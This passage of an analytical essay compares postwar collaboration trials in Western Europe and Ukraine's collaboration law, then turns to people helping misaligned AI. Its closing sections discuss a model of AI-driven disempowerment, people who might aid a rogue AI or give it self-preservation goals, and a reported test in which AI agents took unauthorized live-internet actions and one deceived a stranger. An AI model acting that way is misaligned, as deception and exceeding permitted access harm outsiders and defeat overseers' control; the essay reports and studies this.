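Counts also vary by author. For Belgium, *Justice in Post-War Belgium* gives 2,940 death sentences and 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Repression* (2018) gives 1,240, although both give 242 executions. The lower figure probably leaves out people sentenced in their absence. Huyse (2009), in *Belgian and Dutch Purges after World War II Compared*, counts everyone the authorities punished in any form and gets 80,000 for Belgium and 110,000 for the Netherlands. The French row is the least reliable. Rousso (1992) warned in *L'épuration en France* that the older sources seem to underestimate the legal purge.

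Even so, some of the differences are too large to be counting errors. Norway convicted more than twice as large a share of its people as any of the others, mainly because it had made party membership a crime, but its prison rate was close to the Belgian and Dutch rates. Belgium executed about seven times as many people per head as the Netherlands. Dutch courts passed only 154 death sentences, according to HistoryCentral's *Retribution*, so the gap arose at sentencing, before either government considered clemency. It is hard to believe that Belgian collaborators were so much guiltier than Dutch ones.

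### Killings before the courts sat

The execution column leaves out people killed without a trial, who in France were the large majority of those put to death. Teaching material from the Académie de Rennes gives an average of 2.08 summary executions per 10,000 inhabitants across 88 departments. That is about 21 per 100,000, more than five times the rate of legal executions. Most of these killings took place before or during the liberation, when the Resistance had no French court to hand informers to. Some of the dead had certainly betrayed people and some were innocent, but nobody can now say how many of each there were because the evidence was never heard.

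Crowds also shaved women's heads and paraded them through the streets. The historian Fabrice Virgili estimated that this happened to about 20,000 women in France. Many were accused of a relationship with a German, and others of informing on someone or working for the occupier. In Antwerp, women suspected of collaboration were held in the lion cages of the zoo.

Belgian crowds killed far fewer people than French ones. According to Conway, they mostly seized suspects in September 1944 and handed them over to the authorities. A second wave of violence followed in May 1945, when emaciated prisoners were coming home from the German camps and released suspects were back in their old neighbourhoods. Crowds sacked houses and marched people out of town. In Ostend they threw a former Gestapo employee into the harbour, where he drowned. The gendarmerie commander in Mons advised that the only way to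 calm people was to lock up all the former detainees again, investigate businessmen more widely and execute several prominent collaborators. Military courts had been at work for months by then, which weakens the argument that trials prevent lynching, at least where the public thinks the courts are too slow and too lenient.

The authorities locked up large numbers of people before any court had heard their cases. Belgium interned up to 40,000 suspects under a decree of 1918, according to BELSPO's *Internment of suspects of collaboration in Belgium (1944-1946)*. The Netherlands held more than 100,000, and *Van zwarte bladzijde naar zwartboek* (2011) recounts that many wrongs took place in the Dutch camps during the first months. Since the Dutch passed only about 51,000 prison sentences, roughly half of these detainees never received one.

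### Small cases first

In Denmark the least serious cases generally came to court first. By the official figures, 72 percent of the men convicted only of German military service had their first trial by the end of June 1946, compared with 26 percent of those convicted of German police service together with other crimes. Serious cases took longer to investigate. Treason suspects also had to stay in custody until judgment, so the courts hurried through the simple cases before the time in custody could exceed the likely sentence.

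This well-meant haste brought minor offenders to trial when the minimum sentence was four years and public anger was at its height. In June 1946 parliament halved the minimum and allowed release on probation. Lyngholm and Lundtofte, in *From Revenge to Probation Service*, describe a 25-year-old they call Kurt, who had received four years for serving in the Waffen-SS and had followed his lawyer's advice not to appeal. Later in 1946 he wrote to the police chief in Viborg to point out that the minimum was now two years and that something should be done about sentences like his.

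The Danes did try to correct this. Even before the reform, judges found mitigating circumstances in most cases of simple military service and gave sentences of less than four years. The high courts reduced 48 percent of the men's sentences they heard on appeal and increased 17 percent. Only 26 percent of those convicted served their full term. But reductions became common too late to help many minor offenders, who had already served their sentences. Lyngholm and Lundtofte conclude that the people convicted of the most serious crimes benefited most.

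Norwegian sentences also became milder, and the justice ministry set up a committee to even out the differences through pardons. By October 1951, 2,315 prisoners had been pardoned. Governments reviewed their own early sentences and found many of them too harsh. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than a comparison of average sentences in 1945 and 1948, which would be misleading because the later defendants had often done worse things.

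### Who escaped

A Danish newspaper joked that lawyers had invented what engineers could not, a fine-meshed net that caught the small fish and let the big ones through. The statistics partly support this. More than half of the convicted Danes had done German military service, while only about one in twelve were convicted of profiteering alone. The custody rule did not apply to profiteers, and a third of the male profiteers spent no time in detention before trial, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the men convicted only of military service. Nearly 70 percent of the profiteers' cases came up in 1947 or later, after anger had subsided.

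Contractors were treated more leniently than volunteers partly because their cases were harder to prove, not only because of favouritism. A court could convict a volunteer in an afternoon using his service record, but proving that a contractor had been improperly eager took months of work on his accounts.

In Belgium the imbalance is harder to excuse. Conway finds that none of the prewar political elite, and very few major industrialists, local notables or civil servants, were held to account, apart from officials whom the Germans had appointed. Many of those tried came from the poorest parts of society. Baron de Launoit, an influential industrialist, privately lobbied the prime minister to end the investigations of his wartime business. Some of the powerful men who avoided trial might well have had a good defence, since keeping mines and ministries running was often legitimate. But being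 cleared by a court is different from never being examined, and the public could see that only the powerful escaped examination.

Conviction totals leave out some of what happened to officials. Rouquet (1992), in *L'épuration administrative en France après la Libération*, estimated that the French purged nearly twice as many civil servants as the usual figure suggests. The historian Marc Bergère, quoted in ULaval Nouvelles' *Les misérables* (2007), adds that suspected officials often moved to another part of France, resigned or saw their careers stall. These penalties were real but very mild for anyone who had organised arrests.

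### Crimes against Jews

René Bousquet, Vichy's police chief during the arrests of 1942, came before the High Court in June 1949. The judges acquitted him of treason but found him guilty of national indignity. They sentenced him to five years of national degradation and immediately lifted the penalty because he had helped the Resistance. He then made a career in banking. Prosecutors charged him with crimes against humanity only decades later, and a gunman killed him in 1993 before he could stand trial.

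The High Court had weighed Bousquet's services to the nation against the deportations, much as the Norwegian courts did with Knut Rød. Treason law allowed this but only partly explains it. Few survivors could testify, and many of the dead in France and Belgium had been foreigners whom no party represented. The heavier Dutch sentences for betraying Jews show that judges could have done better under laws of the same period.

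The neglect also influenced what people later remembered. In *Jodenvervolging en daderprocessen in België en Nederland (1944-1951)*, Wouters and Zurné (2016) write that the famous trials of Holocaust perpetrators strongly influenced later memory and historical writing, but that the influence of the many small trials just after the war is much harder to determine.

### Amnesty and early release

French prisons held about 40,000 people for collaboration in 1945 and about 13,000 at the end of 1948. Parliament passed broad amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953, after which fewer than 1,000 remained in prison. The 1953 law paid tribute to the Resistance and stated that amnesty was neither rehabilitation nor revenge. In Denmark, even some of the worst offenders were free within about ten years. Slægtshistorisk Forening for Storkøbenhavn's *Retsopgøret* (2023) mentions Grethe Bartram, an informer whose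 death sentence was commuted to life imprisonment and who left prison in 1956.

Norway's reasons for easing its punishments are unusually well documented. A law of July 1948 allowed prisoners sentenced to between six months and eight years to leave after serving half their time. The next year the government proposed to let most former convicts return to their occupations, because the economy needed their skills and the Cold War made national unity seem urgent. A civil servant noted that losing their rights made people feel excluded from society and more bitter. The ministry also believed that the public thought officials had "overshot the mark", but it assured parliament that the change did not imply a new opinion of the trials.

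Parliament went further than the government had asked. People with sentences of up to a year could vote again from 9 May 1950, five years after the liberation, and a law of 1953 restored the vote to most of the others. By 1958 only 65 people still lacked full voting rights, and by 1963 no one did.

Belgium declared no amnesty. It released many prisoners early in the 1950s but was slow to restore civil rights. Conway wrote in 1997 that some former collaborators still lacked them.

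It was reasonable to shorten sentences that courts had passed in anger, but an amnesty is a crude way to do it because it is usually based on the length of the sentence. In Norway, an informer and a passive party member serving equal terms could both apply for release halfway through, although the party member should perhaps never have gone to prison. The other aims of the amnesties, such as filling jobs and uniting the country against the Soviet Union, had nothing to do with what any prisoner deserved.

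### Making citizens again

The drafters of the Danish treason law had written that the educational side of punishment must generally be set aside. Within months Mogens Fog, a minister who had been prominent in the resistance, argued that punishment was not enough. He feared that the convicts would become a "criminal pariah caste" and remain enemies of democracy for life. This public safety argument persuaded people who did not want to forgive anyone.

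The Belgian and Dutch governments reached a similar conclusion, according to *Re-education in times of transitional justice* (2015). Both soon decided that the large majority of collaborators needed re-education to return to society as democratic citizens, but they had different ideas of what had gone wrong. Lyngholm and Lundtofte summarise the historian Helen Grevers's finding that Belgium, a country divided between national communities, tried to make prisoners love their nation and state. Dutch officials thought that collaborators had mostly acted from economic and social motives, so they concentrated on economic and social conditions.

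The Dutch approach seems better for people who had joined the occupier for a wage. It was also more practical, because an official can check whether a man has found work. Love of country is much harder to check, and a prisoner who wants to go home has good reason to profess it. But a job does nothing to change a convinced Nazi's mind. The Belgians had some reason to worry about this, because many Flemish collaborators had wanted to break up the Belgian state.

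The Netherlands also relied on ordinary people to take the prisoners back. Grevers (2009), in *'Enkel en alleen in dit geval'* ("only and exclusively in this case"), studied people's pleas for the release of former collaborators. The phrase is presumably how someone would ask for mercy for a neighbour without objecting to the purge as a whole.

Denmark chose work, as the Dutch did. Lyngholm and Lundtofte followed about 100 convicts through prison and a two-year period of supervision. The prisons gave them some schooling but no intensive political re-education. Afterwards a state probation office helped the poorest with clothes and small loans. About a third of the minor offenders found steady work, while the others mostly moved between short, badly paid jobs. One man in Viborg lost his job after eight days because his colleagues told the boss to choose between him and them.

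Former members of the Hipo, a Danish auxiliary police force that had worked with the Gestapo, did better. Of the 67 in the sample, 50 had good prospects at the end of supervision, and resocialisation failed completely in only four cases. They had come out around 1950, when unemployment was low and people had begun to forget. The sample is small and two years is too short to judge how someone's life turned out, but the people with lighter sentences had met most of the hostility, which is the reverse of what most people would have chosen.

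### Conway's defence

Critics of the purge have called it victors' justice and complained that its outcomes were arbitrary. In Belgium, Cardinal Van Roey criticised the excesses of the repression as early as February 1945, and Catholic and royalist circles soon denounced it as one-sided justice that served the communists. In Norway, the public became more sceptical as the years passed after the occupation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Social Law and Social Policy's *Postwar Justice in Norway and Denmark, 1945-1965*.

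The first charge is partly true, given the resistance's influence on Norway's decrees and France's juries. But the judges came from the same country as the defendants, and in Belgium the wish to punish extended far beyond a small group of victors. Conway used secret reports by censors who opened thousands of letters a week in the spring of 1945. The censors found an overwhelming demand for harsher and faster punishment, well beyond what any large party wanted. He warns that both the censors and the people writing to distant relatives may have exaggerated. The letters are good evidence that the purge was popular, but they don't show whether it was fair.

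The charge of arbitrariness is much stronger. Conway largely concedes it, since he thinks improvised courts with few resources could hope for only rough justice. But he objects to using these failures to discredit the trials as a whole. The trials also pursued people who had caused real suffering, and tried to do so in a way that restored principles of law. In his words, their "purpose was not unworthy", and not all the verdicts were wrong.

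This is a convincing defence of holding trials at all. The alternatives in 1944 were to let informers and torturers go home or to leave their punishment to their neighbours, and both would have been worse. It is a weaker defence of making a man serve four years when a later court would have given him two. A worthy purpose doesn't make his sentence fair, and the Danish reviews suggest that a state can admit such mistakes without giving up the purpose.

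The case of Irma Laplasse shows that a court could be right to convict someone but still punish her too harshly. In September 1944 she told German soldiers near the Belgian coast where resistance fighters were holding prisoners, including her son. The Germans attacked, and several resistance men died. A court sentenced her to death, and a firing squad shot her in May 1945. Many Flemish nationalists came to regard her as a martyr, and in 1995 Belgium's highest court annulled the verdict. A military court retried the case the next year and again found her guilty, but replaced the death penalty with life imprisonment.

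### The Dutch archive

The Dutch files on collaboration contain about 30 million pages. For decades, readers needed special permission to see them. The legal restriction expired on 1 January 2025, and a group of Dutch institutions had planned to put scans online from that month so that anyone could search them by name.

The Dutch data protection authority warned shortly beforehand that this would break privacy law. European data protection rules cover only the living, and most of the suspects were dead. But the files also contain medical details, family quarrels and accusations about witnesses, victims and children, some of whom might still be alive. The National Archives postponed putting the files online. In January it opened the paper originals to visitors in The Hague and published a searchable list of about 425,000 names.

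Relatives of victims had good reasons to want the files online. Many still did not know who had betrayed their family, and elderly people abroad could not easily travel to a reading room. Descendants of suspects had reason to fear this. Danish convicts had spoken of being branded, and their children sometimes inherited the shame.

The compromise was probably lawful, but the list is unfair to many of the people on it. Only about one in five ever appeared before a court. A name on the list means that someone opened a file, which could concern a murder or a neighbour's baseless complaint. A person who searches from home can't tell which, because the papers that would clear an innocent person are in The Hague.

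## What happens when trials are threatened while the occupation lasts?

The Norwegian, Belgian and Dutch governments in exile in London issued much of their purge law while the Germans still occupied their countries. The decrees gave later courts law to apply, but ministers also hoped that fear of punishment would change how people behaved during the occupation. If that fear kept even a few hundred people from informing, that would be a good reason to announce trials early, whatever one thinks of the trials themselves.

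A threat of trial might deter people from joining the occupier's police, but it can also backfire with those who have already joined. If a policeman expects the same sentence whether he leaves now or serves to the end, the threat gives him no reason to leave. Since he will face a court only if the occupier loses, it even gives him a reason to help the occupier win.

### Kalyvas on control

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that collaboration, by which he means help to any armed side, including rebels, depends mostly on which side controls an area rather than which side people prefer. Whichever side has its men in a village day and night will tend to get information, food and recruits there, even from people who disliked it before it arrived.

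Kalyvas sorted places into five zones, ranging from full government control to full rebel control, with an evenly contested zone in the middle. A garrison can punish people who refuse to help and protect its helpers from the other side's revenge. It can also hand out jobs and food, and people who expect it to stay have good reason to come to terms with it. Kalyvas tested the theory's predictions about selective killing on villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation, and the predictions fitted fairly well. The theory is less useful for explaining convinced fascists like Marcel Déat, who would have supported Germany anyway. Control can also result partly from help, since an army with good informers can hold a valley more easily.

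A government in exile cannot punish collaborators during the occupation or protect people who refuse to collaborate. Whether people believe its threat of trials depends on who they expect to control their town later, so the threat is least believable while the occupier is winning and can recruit easily. By the time the front approaches and people start to believe the threat, many have already collaborated.

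Kalyvas also argued that violence controls people only if it discriminates between them. If rebels kill villagers whether or not they obeyed, obedience offers no safety, and the survivors may turn to the other side for protection. He later applied this to the Security Battalions, Greek units that fought the resistance with German weapons, arguing that violence by the communist-led resistance had driven some men to enlist. A threat of trial presumably works similarly, because people need to know what they could do to escape punishment.

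### Warnings from London and Algiers

Norway is probably the best place to look for a deterrent effect, because its exile government made membership of Quisling's party a crime in January 1942 and official statistics record the party's size. Membership peaked in September 1943, twenty months after the decree and well after the German defeat at Stalingrad. Recruitment had been much faster in the winter of 1940–41, so the decree may have slowed it, but most people drawn to the party had probably joined by 1942 anyway. The figures rule out a mass exodus but not a modest effect, because no count seems to separate members who resigned for fear of a trial from those who had quarrelled with the party or lost interest.

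The Allied leaders also tried deterrence. In the Moscow Declaration of November 1943, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin warned Germans who had not yet shed innocent blood to "beware lest they join the ranks of the guilty". The wording was sensible because it gave people who had not taken part a reason to stay out, but it offered nothing to those who already had.

French resisters made their threats more personal by posting miniature coffins to collaborators and printing names in the underground press. Then de Gaulle's committee in Algiers made an example of Pierre Pucheu, who as Vichy's interior minister had been involved in choosing hostages for the Germans to shoot. Pucheu broke with Vichy and travelled to North Africa in May 1943 to join the fight against Germany. General Henri Giraud, who commanded the French forces there, had given him permission to come. The committee arrested him, and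 a firing squad shot him in March 1944. Given what he had done, the prosecution was justified. But Vichy officials who were thinking of changing sides now knew that a safe conduct from Giraud might not protect them from de Gaulle.

Joseph Darnand, the head of the Milice, may have been trapped on the German side. His overtures to the Resistance in 1943 failed, and that August he swore an oath to the Waffen-SS. He might have done so even if the Resistance had welcomed him, and few resisters would have wanted him. But with no prospect of forgiveness, he could keep his freedom only if Germany won.

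When liberation seemed close, many collaborators behaved as the entrapment argument predicts. On 5 September 1944, which the Dutch call Mad Tuesday, false reports spread that Allied troops were about to free the whole country, and tens of thousands of Dutch Nazis and their families crowded into trains going east. Several thousand men of the Milice had also retreated to Germany by that autumn, and many ended up in the Waffen-SS. By then they clearly expected to be punished. Some feared mobs rather than trials, but either fear kept them with the Germans.

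### The pardon for Gil's brigade

Soviet collaborators had unusually strong reason to fear surrendering to their own side. Stalin's Order 270 of August 1941 treated officers who let themselves be captured as deserters and allowed the arrest of their families. A captured officer who then served the Germans had little reason to think he could go home.

Vladimir Gil was one of these officers. The Germans captured him in 1941, and under the name Rodionov he came to command the Druzhina, a brigade of former Soviet prisoners that the SS used against partisans in Belorussia. In the summer of 1943 its men took part in a large anti-partisan operation in which the Germans and their auxiliaries burned villages and killed thousands of civilians. Local partisans, who were in touch with Gil by then, offered to restore his men to honourable service if they turned their weapons on the Germans. They also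 demanded that he hand over several people whom Moscow particularly wanted. Gil accepted on 16 August 1943, and well over a thousand men went with him after killing the Germans attached to the unit. Moscow gave Gil a medal and renamed his brigade the First Anti-Fascist Partisan Brigade. He died in the fighting the following spring.

The offer of pardon came only four months after the decree that prescribed hanging for traitors. The two policies may have reinforced each other, since the decree made staying with the Germans more dangerous and the pardon gave the men somewhere to go. The Red Army had also just won at Kursk, and Kalyvas would expect that to matter more than either document. But a Volga Tatar battalion in German service had already gone over to partisans near Vitebsk in February, before the decree. The Germans responded to such defections by moving many of their eastern battalions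 to France and other places far from Soviet partisans.

The pardon was plainly worth it militarily. It is harder to defend to the villagers, because some of the men who burned their homes in June were wearing partisan ribbons in September. This kind of pardon helps people in armed units most, because they can bring something valuable with them, and helps a cook or clerk who has nothing to offer least. It also depends on trust. Soviet security officers later investigated many former auxiliaries despite their partisan service, and any government that does this will find it harder to get people to accept its next offer.

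### Resisters of the last hour

In France, the safest time to change sides was the summer of 1944. By common estimates, the Resistance's armed forces grew from about 100,000 men in June to 400,000 in October. Earlier resisters mocked the newcomers, calling the army officers who took their old uniforms out of storage "mothballs". Many of the recruits had been too young to join before or unable to get weapons, so joining late isn't proof of opportunism.

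The Paris police are the most awkward case. In July 1942 they arrested thousands of Jewish families. In August 1944 they went on strike, seized their own headquarters and fought the Germans in the streets, where more than 150 policemen died. That October de Gaulle's government decorated the whole force. Some policemen had belonged to the Resistance for years, and others presumably wanted a good record before the Allies arrived. Crediting late resistance gave both groups a reason to fight and probably shortened the German hold on the city, but it did nothing for the families arrested in 1942.

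### The eight grades of Ukraine's Article 111-1

Russia seized Crimea and part of eastern Ukraine in 2014 and occupied much more in 2022. On 3 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's parliament added Article 111-1, on "collaborative activity", to the criminal code, and it took effect on 15 March. *Four years of "prevention"* (Deputat, Syniuk and Demura, 2026), a study for the Kyiv human rights centre ZMINA, describes the law as mainly preventive, meant to keep citizens from cooperating in places that Russia held or might soon take. The law is a more direct test of deterrence than most of the purge laws because courts are applying it while the occupation continues.

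All eight parts of the article carry a ban of ten to fifteen years on holding certain posts or doing certain work. The text of the first two makes this ban the main punishment. The last column gives the number of judgments up to the end of 2025.

| Part | Conduct | Main penalty | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publicly denying the aggression or calling for support of the occupier | The ban alone | 541 |
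| 2 | Voluntarily taking an ordinary post in an occupation authority | The ban, with or without confiscation | 340 |
| 3 | Spreading propaganda in schools or introducing Russian educational standards | Up to three years in prison, or a milder penalty | 182 |
| 4 | Giving material resources to the occupier's forces or doing business with the occupier | A fine, or three to five years in prison | 284 |
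| 5 | Taking a managerial post or organising an illegal election or referendum | Five to ten years | 924 |
| 6 | Organising political events or information work for the occupier | Ten to twelve years | 66 |
| 7 | Serving in the occupier's courts, police or armed units | Twelve to fifteen years | 765 |
| 8 | Acts under parts 5 to 7 that cause deaths or other serious consequences | Fifteen years or life | 1 |

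The fine in part 4 can reach 170,000 hryvnias, according to *Ответственность за коллаборационизм в Украине 2026* (2026), a guide to the law by the Ukrainian news outlet Факты ICTV. In October 2026, the guide still listed the same range of penalties.

On paper this resembles the better postwar scales. One grade carries no prison sentence, much like French national indignity, and a clerk is treated differently from his director. But it mostly grades people by the post they held, and the penalties rise sharply from one post to the next. An ordinary clerk in an occupation office is barred from certain jobs, while a driver for the occupation police faces at least twelve years in prison, the same minimum as an investigator or a prosecutor.

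In April 2022 parliament added Article 111-2, on aiding the aggressor state. According to Новости Донбасса's *От 10 до 15 лет тюрьмы*, it covers deliberate help to Russia, its forces or its occupation administration with the aim of harming Ukraine, including voluntarily collecting or handing over supplies. It applies to Ukrainians, foreigners and stateless people, but not to Russian citizens, and carries ten to twelve years in prison. The conduct overlaps with part 4 of Article 111-1, so a farmer who sells grain to the occupation administration might get a fine under Article 111-1 or ten years under Article 111-2. Which article applies depends on his purpose, which is among the hardest things for a court to establish.

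### Judgments against absent people

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) reports in *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) that prosecutors had opened 10,495 investigations into collaboration by early December 2025. Deputat and colleagues found 3,103 first-instance judgments in the public register at the end of that year, and only 11 acquittals. Global Rights Compliance, which counted somewhat differently, had found 3,131 judgments under Article 111-1 by late September, 724 under Article 111-2, and 1,880 for treason.

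Authorities recorded 3,207 offences under Article 111-1 in 2023, 2,420 in 2024 and 1,714 in 2025. This decline may have causes other than deterrence. Ukraine regained much territory in the autumn of 2022, which gave investigators a large batch of cases early on. Investigators have also nearly stopped pursuing the two mildest grades, where recorded offences fell from 709 to 64.

Courts have tried most of the recent defendants in their absence. In 2025, they did so for 417 of the 473 people convicted or acquitted under part 5, and for 354 of the 382 under part 7. The only judgment so far under part 8, the gravest grade of the offence, was also against an absent defendant, whom Russia had made mayor of Berdiansk. A court in Zaporizhzhia sentenced him to life in prison for organising the seizure of grain, fuel, vehicles and other property worth more than six billion hryvnias, so no one has yet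 been convicted under part 8 for causing deaths.

These trials create a record and let victims claim compensation. UNN's *Combating collaboration* relays the prosecutors' running totals, so the authorities evidently also want people to know about the convictions. But the entrapment problem is acute for the person convicted. A woman who ran an office in occupied Luhansk and has an eight-year sentence waiting in Kyiv can stay free only if Russia keeps the city or she moves to Russia. Her neighbour, who is considering a similar post, may be more careful after hearing of the sentence. Nobody seems to have measured whether such sentences deter more people than they trap.

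The threat also can't deter people who haven't heard about it. When Ukraine's law was published, many towns were already occupied and had no internet or mobile service, and Russia blocks Ukrainian official websites. Deputat and colleagues report that courts usually treat formal publication as sufficient notice and don't ask whether a defendant could have known about the law. In one case where judges did ask, they relied on the defendant's Instagram messages from late March 2022 and on the availability of Ukrainian channels by satellite. This is better evidence than a Norwegian court had about who was listening to broadcasts from London, but it doesn't show that the defendant knew parliament had made an office job a crime.

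### Firefighters and pension clerks

An occupier has legal duties as well as powers. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets it compel adults to do work needed for public services and for the population's food, shelter, transport and health. Article 111-1 makes no exception for such work.

OHCHR reviewed verdicts against 326 people from June to November 2025 and judged that courts had convicted at least 21 for work an occupier could lawfully make them do. One woman from Luhansk region was sentenced to five years and lost her property after working for two months in the occupation's pension fund. She and the witnesses said she had only helped people with requests and handed out humanitarian aid. Kovalenko's article for the news site Babel, *Ukraine harshly punishes collaborators*, gives the UN's figures for the previous six months as 51 wrongful convictions out of 625. By the UN's standard, most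 of the convictions were not for such work, but one in twelve or sixteen is still a lot of people to imprison or ban from work on those grounds.

Human Rights Watch (2024) documented prosecutions of volunteers and municipal, medical and education workers whose acts, in its view, had caused no public harm. It said courts had sometimes punished people simply for continuing to work, without properly establishing that they meant to undermine Ukraine's security or had damaged it. Kyiv Post mentions similar UN findings about people charged over emergency services and rubbish collection.

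The judgments that Deputat and colleagues read support much of this. In 2025, courts convicted firefighters, drivers and dispatchers of fire and rescue units in at least 11 cases, and managers of public utilities in 25. A director of a state forestry enterprise got twelve years and a senior forester at a similar enterprise got six, because different courts applied different parts of the law. A so-called education minister in occupied Luhansk was charged under part 3, which has a maximum sentence of three years, while a deputy education minister in Crimea was charged under part 5, which has a minimum of five.

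Coercion has rarely succeeded as a defence. Ukraine's Supreme Court has held that voluntarily taking a post is enough for guilt, whatever the person did in it. Courts increasingly infer that a defendant acted voluntarily from the fact that he did not leave occupied territory. Yet OHCHR describes leaving as very difficult, with no direct crossing points, many checkpoints and long detours through Russia. Ukraine's parliament has recognised the pressure on people under occupation in a citizenship law passed in June 2025, under which taking a Russian passport in occupied territory does not count as voluntary.

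The Supreme Court seemed to soften its position slightly in December 2025. In a forester's case, it accepted that people under occupation may work to support themselves and that a judge should consider what the work involved, but it still rejected the forester's argument. One judge wrote separately that reading the law so broadly leaves people to choose between "poverty and hunger, or long-term imprisonment in the event of de-occupation". Two days later, the court held in another case that prosecutors must prove voluntariness beyond reasonable doubt. If lower courts apply that requirement rigorously, it could help defendants more than any general statement about the Geneva Conventions.

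The dissenting judge's point matters for deterrence as well as fairness. A threat to prosecute all work under occupation will most affect people who hope Ukraine will return, because they expect to face its courts. They may quit their jobs at the waterworks or the fire station, and people who expect Russia to stay can replace them because they have less to fear. OHCHR warns that the prosecutions can deter work that civilians depend on. If so, the law would harm the people it is supposed to protect without weakening the occupation much.

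### Eight bills and a way back

Ukrainian officials do not appear to have answered these criticisms point by point. The closest to a reply is a two-hour discussion that Kovalenko organised between Oleksandr Zhyla, a senior official in the Prosecutor General's Office who helps oversee these investigations, and Oleksandr Bakumov, a member of parliament's law enforcement committee. The points she drew from it amount to substantial concessions, including requiring proof of harm, defining the occupation administration more narrowly and turning the first two parts into administrative offences. Rescuers who put out fires in people's homes should not count as criminals unless they also served Russian military units. Helping or joining the Russian army would become treason.

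Bakumov had written a bill himself, one of at least eight, but according to Kovalenko parliament had not returned to the subject for three years. Deputat and colleagues, writing in the spring of 2026, report that the law had still not been amended since 2022. They attribute this to disagreement among politicians and a reluctance to change the law before the active fighting ends. The reluctance is understandable, since few politicians in a country under attack want to look lenient towards collaborators. But if the law is mainly meant to influence people under occupation, a change made after the fighting ends will come too late to do that.

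Meanwhile, the threat of trial has become less certain. In November 2025 the United States presented a peace framework that reportedly included an amnesty for wartime actions, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Ukraine* (2026). Someone deciding whether to join the occupation police may now reasonably hope never to be tried. A general amnesty would also free people who had already served the occupation from their fear of Ukraine's return, but it would treat a torturer and a pension clerk alike. Deputat and colleagues prefer to decriminalise the mildest offences, use bans on public office instead, and consider a dedicated amnesty law.

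The most useful proposal in Kovalenko's account is an exemption for people who document their cooperation and report it to Ukrainian authorities at the first opportunity. Ukraine's treason law already has a similar provision for people who report that an enemy has recruited them. The exemption would give a compromised official a reason to stop, or at least to pass on what he knows. Unlike the pardon for Gil's brigade, it would not depend on his bringing a thousand armed men with him. At present, people who come forward can be detained even if a court later acquits them. A prison officer from Kherson said she had travelled to Kyiv after learning that the authorities wanted her, and they detained her. A court acquitted her in December 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that she had held a post under the Russians.

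The words "at the first opportunity" would need generous interpretation. Russian security officers would probably treat a message to Kyiv as espionage, and for many people the first safe opportunity will come only when Ukrainian troops arrive. By then it will be hard to tell a sincere report from a late excuse, unless the person has kept notes or earlier did something that required more sacrifice than writing a letter.

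## Where does the comparison with AI accomplices hold, and where does it fail?

A Ukrainian who takes a job in the occupation's pension office may never have heard of Article 111-1, but she knows whose army is in her town. Someone who helps a misaligned AI might not even know whom or what they are helping. The few people who have applied the language of collaboration to AI have hardly discussed this difference.

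### Collaborationists in a model of the AI industry

The most precise use of the word comes from two researchers in MIT's physics department. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, ask why people whose livelihoods AI threatens do so little to help one another. They model a conflict between a "pro-human movement", which wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people, and an "AI replacement movement", which wants unchecked deployment. Each battle moves the front one step, until one side has nothing left. A side that splits into many parts brings less strength to each battle. If the pro-human movement has *m* parts, the other side has *n*, and the other side is *s* times as strong overall, then in the simplest version the pro-human movement wins the whole conflict with probability

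$$q(m)=\frac{1-(sm/n)^m}{1-(sm/n)^{m+n}}$$

Suppose the other side has two parts and three times the strength. The pro-human movement then has a 10 percent chance if it is split in two and about a 21 percent chance if it unites. But uniting costs each member something now (*c*), while the benefit of winning (*b* in each later period) comes only afterwards, and people discount the future at some rate *r*. A member refuses to unite if

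$$\frac{b}{c\,(e^{r}-1)}\,\bigl[q(m_1)-q(m_0)\bigr]<1$$

where the movement would go from *m*₀ parts to the smaller number *m*₁. In the example, he refuses unless he values the whole stream of later benefits at about nine times the cost or more.

Park and Tegmark define a collaborationist as someone for whom *b* is negative, meaning he expects to do better if his own movement loses. The left side is then negative too, so he refuses however small the cost. They distinguish him from the defeatist, who would like his side to win but thinks the enemy is too strong for uniting to be worth the effort. The distinction fits 1940 rather well. A Frenchman who had accepted Germany's victory as a fact could change his mind after Stalingrad, but the battle gave a collaborationist like Marcel Déat no such reason to change his.

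The model exaggerates what one collaborationist can do, because it lets any single member veto unity. Resistance networks in France could form without the consent of collaborationists such as Marcel Déat.

The paper's two real-world examples also fit its definition badly. One is Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method. He told a conference in Shanghai that AIs would displace people and that "we should not resist it". He was giving a view about what ought to happen and did not claim that he would gain from it. The other example is the specialists who automate other people's work for salaries of up to $900,000. Those salaries pay for work done now and don't depend on the AI replacement movement winning. A specialist might well lose her own job if it did win. She resembles the French contractor who took German money and hoped for an Allied landing.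 A definition based on expected gain from victory excludes him, although he is one of the most common figures in the history of wartime collaboration.

The model also includes no misaligned AI. The opponents are companies and their supporters, so little in the paper applies to people who help a machine with goals of its own.

Online discussions of AI risk use the word "quisling", sometimes half in jest, for someone who would willingly help a rogue AI. One distinguishes quislings who share the AI's goals from those who care about the AI itself, perhaps after years of treating it as a friend. The second type has a fairly good wartime parallel in the devotion some of Pétain's old soldiers felt for him. An AI companion could presumably build that kind of attachment with each user separately. Gizmodo describes a related idea from a paper connected with Britain's AI Safety Summit, in which "AI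 sympathizers" give a system the goal of self-preservation because they see advanced machines as a stage of evolution. But these people would be creating the danger before there was a rogue AI to collaborate with.

Nearly everyone in these accounts helps willingly. The model could count a threat among the reasons not to unite, and it allows for people who misjudge the enemy's strength or their own interests, but it doesn't account for people who don't realise they are taking part. The quisling categories also leave out people who are coerced or deceived, and those who simply go to work, who were by far the largest group during the war.

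### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from a stranger by deceiving him. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body testing the agent, describes the incident in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total on the live internet. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

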